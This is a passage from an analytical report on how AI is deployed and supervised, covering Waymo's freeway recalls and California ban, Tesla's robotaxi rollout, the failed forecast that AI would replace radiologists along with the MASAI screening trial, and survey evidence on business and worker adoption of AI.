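This is still a small amount of supervision. If each stop took a worker two minutes, the quarter's stops would take about 5,400 hours, the work of ten or eleven full-time employees. Waymo needs more than that, because somebody has to be free whenever a car needs help. At an average of 15 miles an hour, human drivers would have spent 2.2 million hours covering the same distance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of people's work, but in robotaxis supervision replaces only a tiny part of the work that driving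 provided. Waymo also needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars, as taxi firms always have.

### Onto the freeway and off again

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, nearly two years after it began testing them with employees in Phoenix. The service started around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix and later expanded to Miami and Austin. Freeways made much longer trips practical, such as the 45-mile ride from San Francisco's City Hall to San Jose's airport.

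In May 2026, several Waymo robotaxis drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped all its freeway rides. In June it filed a recall covering 3,871 cars, and the recall report described more than a dozen such incidents. For a robotaxi company, a recall mostly means changing the software.

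Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The changes had not solved the problem. Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. There were three more closed-lane incidents on 9 November.

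The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the DMV's spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that incidents had continued despite the restriction and fixes that followed the May incidents. By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in every other state.

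Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One dealt with cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, which Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other dealt with closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo's only remedy at the end of November was to keep the cars off freeways.

California will let Waymo's driverless cars back on freeways when the company shows that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The state has set no date. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and that Waymo tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. Its freeway operations are back to where they were in 2017.

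The insurer in the first section would use this kind of partial demotion if its agent began to mishandle water damage. But Waymo's overall safety record gave little warning of the problem. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and none of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have changed that figure. Because closed lanes make up a tiny share of the miles a car drives, a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous to the workers in those lanes.

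Remote staff are also a weak safeguard against this kind of error, because a car that misidentifies a closed lane as open detects no problem that would prompt it to stop and request help.

### Tesla since 2025

Tesla has now adopted Waymo's approach. In June 2025 it started a taxi service in part of Austin with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began offering the public rides without one. By June the service covered the whole metropolitan area, but only about 20 cars were running without staff, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务* (刘, 2026), a report in China's *National Business Daily*. Musk had planned to have 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025. Tesla had registered 42 robotaxis in Texas, compared with Waymo's 577, and had withdrawn 158 staffed cars from the San Francisco area. Musk said he was waiting for a new version of the software before expanding.

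Tesla's mileage has since grown quickly. In July the company reported 380,000 miles without anyone supervising from inside the car, and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total had passed one million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo passed 300 million miles in October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

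The July figure would be weak evidence of safety even if "notable" were clearly defined. If human drivers had one serious crash every five million miles, an average driver would have a 93% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. Between July 2025 and April 2026, Tesla's Austin taxis had 17 known crashes, all with an employee on board, and two caused minor injuries.

Tesla could still overtake Waymo. Its cars are cheaper, because they use cameras instead of laser sensors and don't depend on detailed maps, and customers already own millions of them. When Musk predicted a million robotaxis, he was counting on a software update to turn those cars into taxis. If such an update ever works, Tesla could add more robotaxis in weeks than Waymo has in a decade. So far, Tesla has expanded its driverless service one area at a time.

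### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents already spread in the way Musk hoped Tesla's robotaxis would. An AI company needs more computing power to serve more customers, while Waymo needs another car for every 111 rides a week, and somewhere to park and charge it. Waymo's slow growth since 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how fast agents could spread.

The years before 2020 are more relevant to AI agents. Waymo had few cars then because it did not yet trust them to drive alone, and building more would not have helped. Agents may face a similar delay in work where a single mistake can do serious harm and nobody checks the result in time. In other work, they can be deployed earlier under human supervision, as Tesla's driver-assistance software was. An agent that gets nine out of ten draft letters right is useful to a clerk who reads them, while a driverless taxi has to be far more reliable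 to be useful.

Waymo's recalls covered every car it had because all of them run much the same software. Unlike a tired taxi driver, who endangers one taxi, a software fault can affect any car that meets the same conditions. Copies of an AI agent also share their faults, and a company can deploy many more copies than cars before anyone notices a fault.

An operating domain is also harder to define for software. Waymo can take its cars off freeways and change nothing else, since freeways are easy to identify on a map. An insurer can keep its agent away from claims above £500, but it can't easily exclude claims with misleading photographs, because the agent would have to recognise them first. Waymo had the same problem with closed freeway lanes, and ended up keeping its cars off freeways entirely.

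The biggest difference is probably that advanced AI lacks a common measure of safety. Road safety can be measured in crashes per mile and compared with a long record of human driving. Even so, companies and regulators count different things: California includes any contact, however light, Waymo prefers to cite serious crashes, and Tesla reported "notable" incidents. It also takes a very long time to prove that a fleet is safer than human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. Waymo has only recently driven that far, and it changed its software many times along the way.

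AI agents have no standard unit of work equivalent to a mile driven. One task might be a £20 refund and another a change to a hospital's patient records, so counting tasks completed without an error is of little use for comparing firms. An insurer can still measure its own agent's performance on its own claims, as long as somebody finds the errors. These can be harder to notice than a car crash, because a wrongly refused claim may look like any other refusal until the customer complains.

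Stopping is also less simple for an agent than for a car. A car can usually pull over and wait when its software is uncertain, although pulling over was the wrong response for Cruise's taxi. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system may leave some records duplicated and others missing, and a person then has to work out which records were affected.

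## What happened to the forecast that AI would replace radiologists?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would be better than these doctors at interpreting X-rays and other medical scans (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026). Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) dates the remark to November 2016, so even the longer deadline has now passed. The United States has more radiologists than it had then, and hospitals can't find enough of them.

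The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience. He remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnosis of images from Hinton's advice to stop training doctors. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction but not to give the advice, which depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals would respond.

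Following the advice was also risky for anyone who wasn't sure the prediction was right. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, they would now be missing the doctors who qualified between 2022 and 2026, roughly a thousand a year, and would need another five years to train replacements.

Hinton has since withdrawn part of the claim. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now predicted that a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. By June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted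 AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called the original "a bad prediction".

### More radiologists and more AI products

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active American radiologists rose by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The writer Deena Mousa, quoted by Gans, gives a lower figure of $520,000, up 48% from 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so pay rose by about 9% in real terms. In 2025, vacancy rates were at a record high, and there were a record 1,208 training posts.

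The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its number of radiologists by 55% since 2016, to 400, while putting more than 250 AI models into use, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The shortage of radiologists extends to the technologists who operate the scanners, and the San Francisco Bay Area lacks about 600 of them, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

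The number of AI products has grown at the same time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had 1,614 AI devices on its list as of 4 September 2026. About 76% of them, or roughly 1,230, were for radiology, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025, up from 235 in 2024.

FDA authorisation is weak evidence that a product helps patients. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that of the 1,430 AI devices one study counted up to the end of 2025, 1,376 went through a streamlined process called 510(k). In that process, a company mainly has to show that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. MIT researchers found registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time instead of testing software on old images, for only 0.3% of radiology tools, according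 to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

The FDA's list also doesn't record how many hospitals use each product, and companies' own figures can be unreliable. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, says more than 60% of Germany's organised screening programme runs on its software. But its press release gives more than 50%, and its newsletter page roughly 50%, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

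### Why good test results did not remove the doctor

Most of these products answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib. To cover even a modest part of a day's work with AI, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and know which to use for each patient. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert in San Francisco, told The Pennsylvania Gazette in *Premature Autopsy* that the people making these predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

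A model can also do well in a study and worse in another hospital. Vara describes how its software's performance shifts when it is used with different scanners, ways of working or patient age groups. Because there are so few prospective trials, a hospital often can't tell in advance how much worse a model will perform. Mousa adds that a company needs a new approval if it retrains an approved model to fix such a problem.

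Liability discourages hospitals from removing the doctor even where the software is accurate. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because hospitals running the same software would all share its faults, as Waymo's cars share theirs. Payment rules also discourage hospitals from removing the doctor. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays one fee for taking a scan and another for a doctor's interpretation of it, so a hospital that left out the doctor would usually lose the second fee.

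According to Mousa, reading scans is also only about a third of a radiologist's work. The rest includes supervising examinations, deciding how a patient should be scanned, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. This limits how many jobs faster reading can remove. If AI made reading instant but each scan still needed all the other work, each scan would take two-thirds of the time, and the same doctors could handle 50% more scans. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 50%.

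The number of scans tends to grow when scanning becomes easier. The first reason Hinton gave in June 2026 for his mistake was that "health care is elastic", meaning that doctors would order more scans if they could get more of them read.

### The MASAI trial

The best test of giving AI part of a radiologist's work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or AI-supported screening.

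The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the doctors. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one doctor read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two doctors read those that scored 10. No woman was declared healthy by the software alone.

This reduced the number of readings by 44%. In the trial's first analysis, doctors made 46,345 readings for 39,996 women in the AI group, about 1.16 per woman. Because the rule still required a doctor to read every scan, even perfect software could not have cut the readings by much more than half.

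*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates in the first row of the table. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

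| Measure | With AI | Two doctors, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom doctors did not recall | 98.5% | 98.5% |

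The trial mainly tested whether using fewer readers led to more missed cancers. The researchers decided in advance that the AI method would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed narrowly. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

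The increase in cancers found at screening is much stronger evidence, though its value to patients is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some tumours that would never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit was real, since most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Data on deaths from breast cancer would be better evidence, but they take many years to collect.

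The result also comes from only one version of the software. When researchers tested that version and a newer one on past mammograms, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. An upgrade therefore changes which women get a second reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so with either one, most of these hardest-to-detect cancers would not have had a second reader.

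Many Swedish regions have begun using the method anyway, according to Lund University. Breast radiologists are scarce, and adopting the method requires little more than connecting the software to existing systems.

### Do doctors use AI predictions well?

The trial could not separate the benefit of sending scans to the right number of doctors from the benefit of showing doctors what the software had found. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, tested the second benefit directly by having professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

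The AI's predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also mistakenly treated the two as independent evidence, even though both were based on the same image.

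A hypothetical case shows why the second error matters. A patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the flag as independent evidence of equal strength, the odds become 16:9, or 64%. But if the AI has only detected what the radiologist already saw, the probability is still 31%.

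Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either a doctor or AI than to a doctor assisted by AI, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors. This is evidence against the common view that a doctor with AI must be better than either alone. MASAI's results were more favourable to assistance, but its doctors were looking for one disease in one kind of image.

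Doctors can also trust AI too much, as people do with other automation. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, worries most about trainees, because doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise when the AI is wrong.

### Scans that no doctor reads

In a few areas, AI already reports results without a doctor. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. A later product, ChestLink, was certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays by itself, after processing more than 500,000 images under supervision. According to MedImaging, ChestLink might automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reports. AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports that autonomous AI also screens for tuberculosis in places with few doctors.

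In September 2026, Vara received the first European certificate for AI that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The certificate covers only scans that the software classifies as clearly normal, and at least one doctor still reads every other scan. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so this could save radiologists much more reading than in MASAI. Vara does not expect any programme to switch immediately, because national guidelines first have to allow it.

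The largest study behind the product, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women in Germany. Doctors found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. The Next Web points out that doctors in PRAIM still read the scans and chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study supports using AI to assist doctors more than it supports having AI read scans without them.

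People supervise the system as a whole instead of approving each normal result. Vara's monitoring software tracks changes in equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls at each site. If these move outside set limits, all the site's scans go back to radiologists. Some developers propose this kind of automatic demotion for AI agents.

However, detection rates are slow to reveal a fault. A site that screens 10,000 women a year and normally finds six cancers per 1,000 expects to find 60, but chance commonly moves that number by about eight in either direction. If the software began to miss a tenth of them, the drop of six would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. Daily signals, such as a shift in risk scores, could reveal some faults much earlier, but not a fault that leaves the scores looking normal.

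### Could the delay be temporary?

Hinton was largely right that AI would learn to read images. Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, although the best evidence is for specific tasks. But he wrongly inferred that hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists.

Some of the obstacles of the past decade are getting smaller. Sina reports that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published a general-purpose medical imaging model in the journal *Science* in September 2026. In the United States, the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to two products that draft reports on chest X-rays, one from Cognita (Hall, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026) and one from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*,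 2026). That status speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

The quality of AI models that write radiology reports still varies widely. A Stanford radiologist compared four and found that between 28% and 67% of their reports were acceptable, and that between 5% and 55% contained invented findings, according to the radiologists' society RSNA. Klenske reports that at the society's meeting in December 2025, the radiologist Warren Gefter called AI that reads all chest X-rays without a doctor "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". Given the pace of AI progress in 2026, that prediction is also risky, at least about what AI will be able to do.

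Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job is highly exposed to AI but is thriving, so he thinks people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* disputes that radiology is a useful test case. This objection seems justified for work that needs no licence, carries little liability and consists mostly of one task. Even for radiologists, the evidence from the past decade is mainly about narrow tools that left a doctor reading every scan.

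Growing demand protects radiologists' jobs only while each additional scan requires some of their time. If software reads most normal scans on its own, hospitals could scan many more people without hiring more radiologists. Radiologists would still have the difficult scans and the rest of their work, which might keep them all busy for years. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years, but that forecast depends on how many scans patients, regulators and insurers will let software read on its own.

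## How fast are businesses and workers adopting AI?

About a quarter of American businesses and nearly half of American workers now use AI in their work. Other estimates for businesses vary from 20% to almost 90%, mostly because researchers count different things as use and survey different people. Use is growing quickly, but in most firms it is still shallow.

### The official figures

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share hovered between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so most of the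 growth came after that.

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six survey rounds and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Health care businesses were slightly above the average, at 27.6%. This is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because a clinic that uses AI only to write letters also counts as a user.

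A British government study found that the share of businesses using at least one AI technology doubled in a year, from 16% to 32% (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). The study came out in October 2026, but its interviewers phoned the 3,503 businesses between January and April, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). A separate survey by Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that use among businesses with ten or more employees rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026.

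Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, also counts only businesses with at least ten employees. It found that 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). The share was 7.7% in 2021. National rates range from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*).

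American firms have become fairly good at forecasting their own AI adoption. According to TechInformed, government economists compared how many firms expected to use AI within six months with how many actually did. In 2023, firms expected use to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21% were.

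### Why the figures disagree

The Census Bureau's estimate of business AI use rose sharply when it changed its survey question. Until November 2025, it asked whether businesses used AI in producing goods or services, and 10% said yes that September. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the share rose to 17.3%. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that the old question left out uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. The new wording added about as much to the share in two months as real growth did in the next eleven, so a chart that joins the two series shows a false surge in adoption.

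Adoption rates also depend on whether you count firms or the people who work in them. Suppose a town has ten firms. One employs 91 people and uses AI, and the other nine employ one person each and don't. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers have an employer that does. If only 30 people at the large firm use it themselves, a survey of workers will give 30%. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found from the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26 that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its workforce.

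Executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. An executive answering for a whole company can say yes if any part of it uses any kind of AI. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), put regular use in at least one business function at nearly 90%. People who answer a consultancy's survey about AI probably work for organisations that are keener on it than average.

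Surveys of workers pick up AI use that employers don't know about or don't report. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask Americans every quarter whether they use generative AI for their jobs. Esposito and Zhang cite their results, in which 33% of employed adults said they did in mid-2024 and 45% in the second quarter of 2026. In Britain, the ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education.

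| Source | Who answers | What counts as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US businesses of all sizes with employees | Any business function in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| UK government, from Ingham | UK businesses | At least one AI technology | January–April 2026 | 32% |
| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | June 2026 | 35% |
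| Eurostat, from The Brussels Times | EU businesses with 10 or more employees | AI technologies | 2025 | 20% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People answering for their organisations | Regular use in at least one function | Published August 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, from Esposito and Zhang | Employed US adults | Generative AI for their job | April–June 2026 | 45% |

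Spending records are another way to measure adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, and its customers are unlikely to be typical of all businesses.

The Census Bureau's survey is probably the best guide to how many American firms use AI, because its sample covers the whole economy and its questions cover a specific, recent period. But only about 10% of businesses replied during the winter of 2025–26. That was still around 117,000 replies, but the estimate could be biased if the firms that reply differ from those that don't.

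### When did the clock start?

AI adoption looks unusually fast or fairly ordinary depending on the start date used. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet around five. This is consistent with counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which they take to be the internet's commercial opening in 1995 and, for generative AI, OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019. By that count, AI took just over seven years to reach 45% of American workers, and the internet took six to reach 42%.

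The choice also changes how far AI is ahead of the personal computer. The table uses Esposito and Zhang's dates to compare how long AI took to reach 45% of workers with how long computers took to reach 46%, which they did in 1993.

| Clock starts with | AI | Computer | Computer's time divided by AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technical breakthrough (the image-recognition system AlexNet, 2012; the microprocessor, 1971) | 13.5 years | 22 years | 1.6 |
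| The first usable product (GPT-2, 2019; the first mass-market PCs, 1977) | 7.25 years | 16 years | 2.2 |
| The product that set the standard (ChatGPT, 2022; the IBM PC, 1981) | 3.5 years | 12 years | 3.4 |

GPT-2 is a doubtful choice for the first usable AI product, because OpenAI at first released only a small version and hardly anyone could have used it to do their job. The computers of 1977, by contrast, were on sale to the public. Counting from ChatGPT instead makes AI adoption look too fast, because ChatGPT came after years of development and people could use it on devices they already owned.

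One way to avoid this problem is to compare how quickly each technology rose through the same range, regardless of when it started. Generative AI took about two years to go from 33% to 45% of workers. Computers took about five years, assuming use grew steadily between surveys. Internet use at work rose from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001, although the two figures may not be fully comparable, and then stayed at 42% until 2003. By this measure, AI is spreading much faster than the computer did but no faster than the internet. The internet's pause also suggests that AI use may not keep growing rapidly for a third year.

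### From trying AI to letting it act alone

The best figure for AI use of any kind is Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate that 45% of American workers use it. Regular use is harder to measure. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, the earlier wave of its adoption study, found in 2025 that 80% of businesses using AI used it at least weekly. If that is still true, about 26% of British businesses now use it weekly. But weekly use can be light. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, yet they averaged only an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

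Far fewer firms have built AI into how they work than use it at all. The ONS found that only 10% of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all businesses with ten or more employees. The average user's number of AI technologies, such as language models or image processing, rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of the smallest firms use AI regularly and 6% have embedded it in daily work across the business. In the United States, Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

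In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues report that 44% of organisations are scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. AI agents are spreading mainly through large companies. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% are scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27%, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "scaling", and a company can scale agents while still requiring a person to approve every step.

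The best available figure for businesses' use of AI that acts alone is very low. In a European Commission survey of small and mid-sized companies, 42% used AI or other software to help manage work, but only 2% fully automated decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). The survey covered management tasks such as scheduling staff and monitoring their performance, so it would not count a technology company's use of agents to write and test code overnight.

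### What people ask Claude to do

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, studies which tasks people give to AI by using a model to classify samples of conversations. Surveys seldom provide this detail. Appel and colleagues found that 36% of conversations on Claude's website and app in August 2025 were about computing and mathematics, mostly programming. Education accounted for about 12% and science for 7%. Since the winter, requests to write new code had risen from 4.1% to 8.6% of use, while requests to fix errors had fallen from 16.1% to 13.3%.

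Appel and colleagues also classify conversations with Claude as directive when the user hands over a complete task and Claude does it with little back-and-forth. The share of directive conversations rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% eight months later. Part of the increase came from a change in the model used to classify conversations. When they reclassified the newer conversations with the older model, the directive share still rose significantly, but by less.

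Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more to it than people who use the website or app. In 77% of the businesses' uses, Claude was completing tasks, either outright or with some feedback, compared with about half on the website and app. The rest were collaborative, such as working on a draft together or asking for an explanation. The higher figure partly reflects the kind of work that suits automated use, such as sorting thousands of invoices, which doesn't require discussing each one.

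People who hand a whole task to Claude may still check the result. A programmer who asks for a complete function may read every line before using it, and Anthropic can't see what happens after the conversation ends. The data also cover only one company's users, who do an unusual amount of programming, and they count conversations, not people or firms. The 39% is therefore evidence that users delegated more within their conversations with Claude, not a measure of how much the whole economy delegates to AI. The figure is more than a year old.

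Appel and colleagues suggest that Claude may have become good enough to finish tasks at the first attempt, or that people may have learned what they could safely hand over. They say a change in who uses Claude could also have contributed to the rise. In countries where few people use Claude, those who do are more likely to hand over complete tasks, even after allowing for the kind of work they do, so newer users don't necessarily delegate less.

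### What holds firms back

British firms most often cite a lack of skills as a barrier to using AI. Ingham reports that 67% of businesses using AI, and 78% of those planning to, cited limited skills or understanding of how they could use it. Among businesses that don't use AI, 65% saw no clear business case or proven return. The share that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year, so some firms seem to have started considering how they might use it.

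Firms reported far fewer obstacles to the ONS, which asked whether anything had prevented or delayed adoption in the past three months. 41% reported no barriers. A lack of expertise affected at most about 18% of firms in any size group, and cost affected between 7% and 14%. Few mentioned regulation or worried employees. Much of the difference is probably because a firm can lack skills without having recently tried and failed to adopt anything.

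Cost matters more to firms that already use AI heavily. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their use. Appel and colleagues found that businesses that connect to Claude were only weakly sensitive to price. They suggest that a bigger obstacle is getting the right information to the model, which may require a firm to reorganise its data.

Esposito and Zhang's economic model helps to explain why a business case can be missing even when AI is cheap. Suppose a task takes a person one hour. If w is the hourly wage, c is the computing cost of an acceptable result (including failed attempts) and v is the fraction of an hour someone spends reviewing and correcting it, AI saves money when

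c + vw < w

A worker paid £24 an hour might give an hour-long task to an AI that does it for £2 of computing. If the worker then spends 15 minutes checking the result, the task costs £8 in total and the firm saves £16. If checking takes 55 minutes, the total is £24 and the firm saves nothing. In that case, cheaper computing could save at most £2 per task, while faster checking could save up to £22. These figures leave out the cost of setting up the system.

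### Productivity so far

People report gains from AI for themselves more often than for their companies. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as in 2025. People tend to be poor judges of their own productivity. Even when they are right, a company gains little if an employee finishes a report sooner but the report then waits a week for a decision.

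Half of the British firms using AI told the government that it had modestly raised their productivity. About nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The gap between these results is smaller when the British figure is given as a share of all firms. Since 32% of British firms use AI, those reporting a gain make up 16% of all firms, compared with the roughly 10% of executives who reported an effect.

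Other studies compare firms or countries. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the European chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found a positive link between AI adoption and output per worker from 2021 to 2025, strongest for image recognition and process automation. Bonney and colleagues found that American firms using AI more widely performed better commercially. Neither result shows that AI was the cause, because well-run firms may both perform better and adopt new technology sooner.

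Executives expect more from the next three years, but on average they still predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by only 1.4% in total.

### Jobs for young workers

The evidence on jobs conflicts most over early-career workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Esposito and Zhang, who review this research, report that the data company Revelio Labs repeated the analysis with online career profiles and found a gap of 20% by August 2026.

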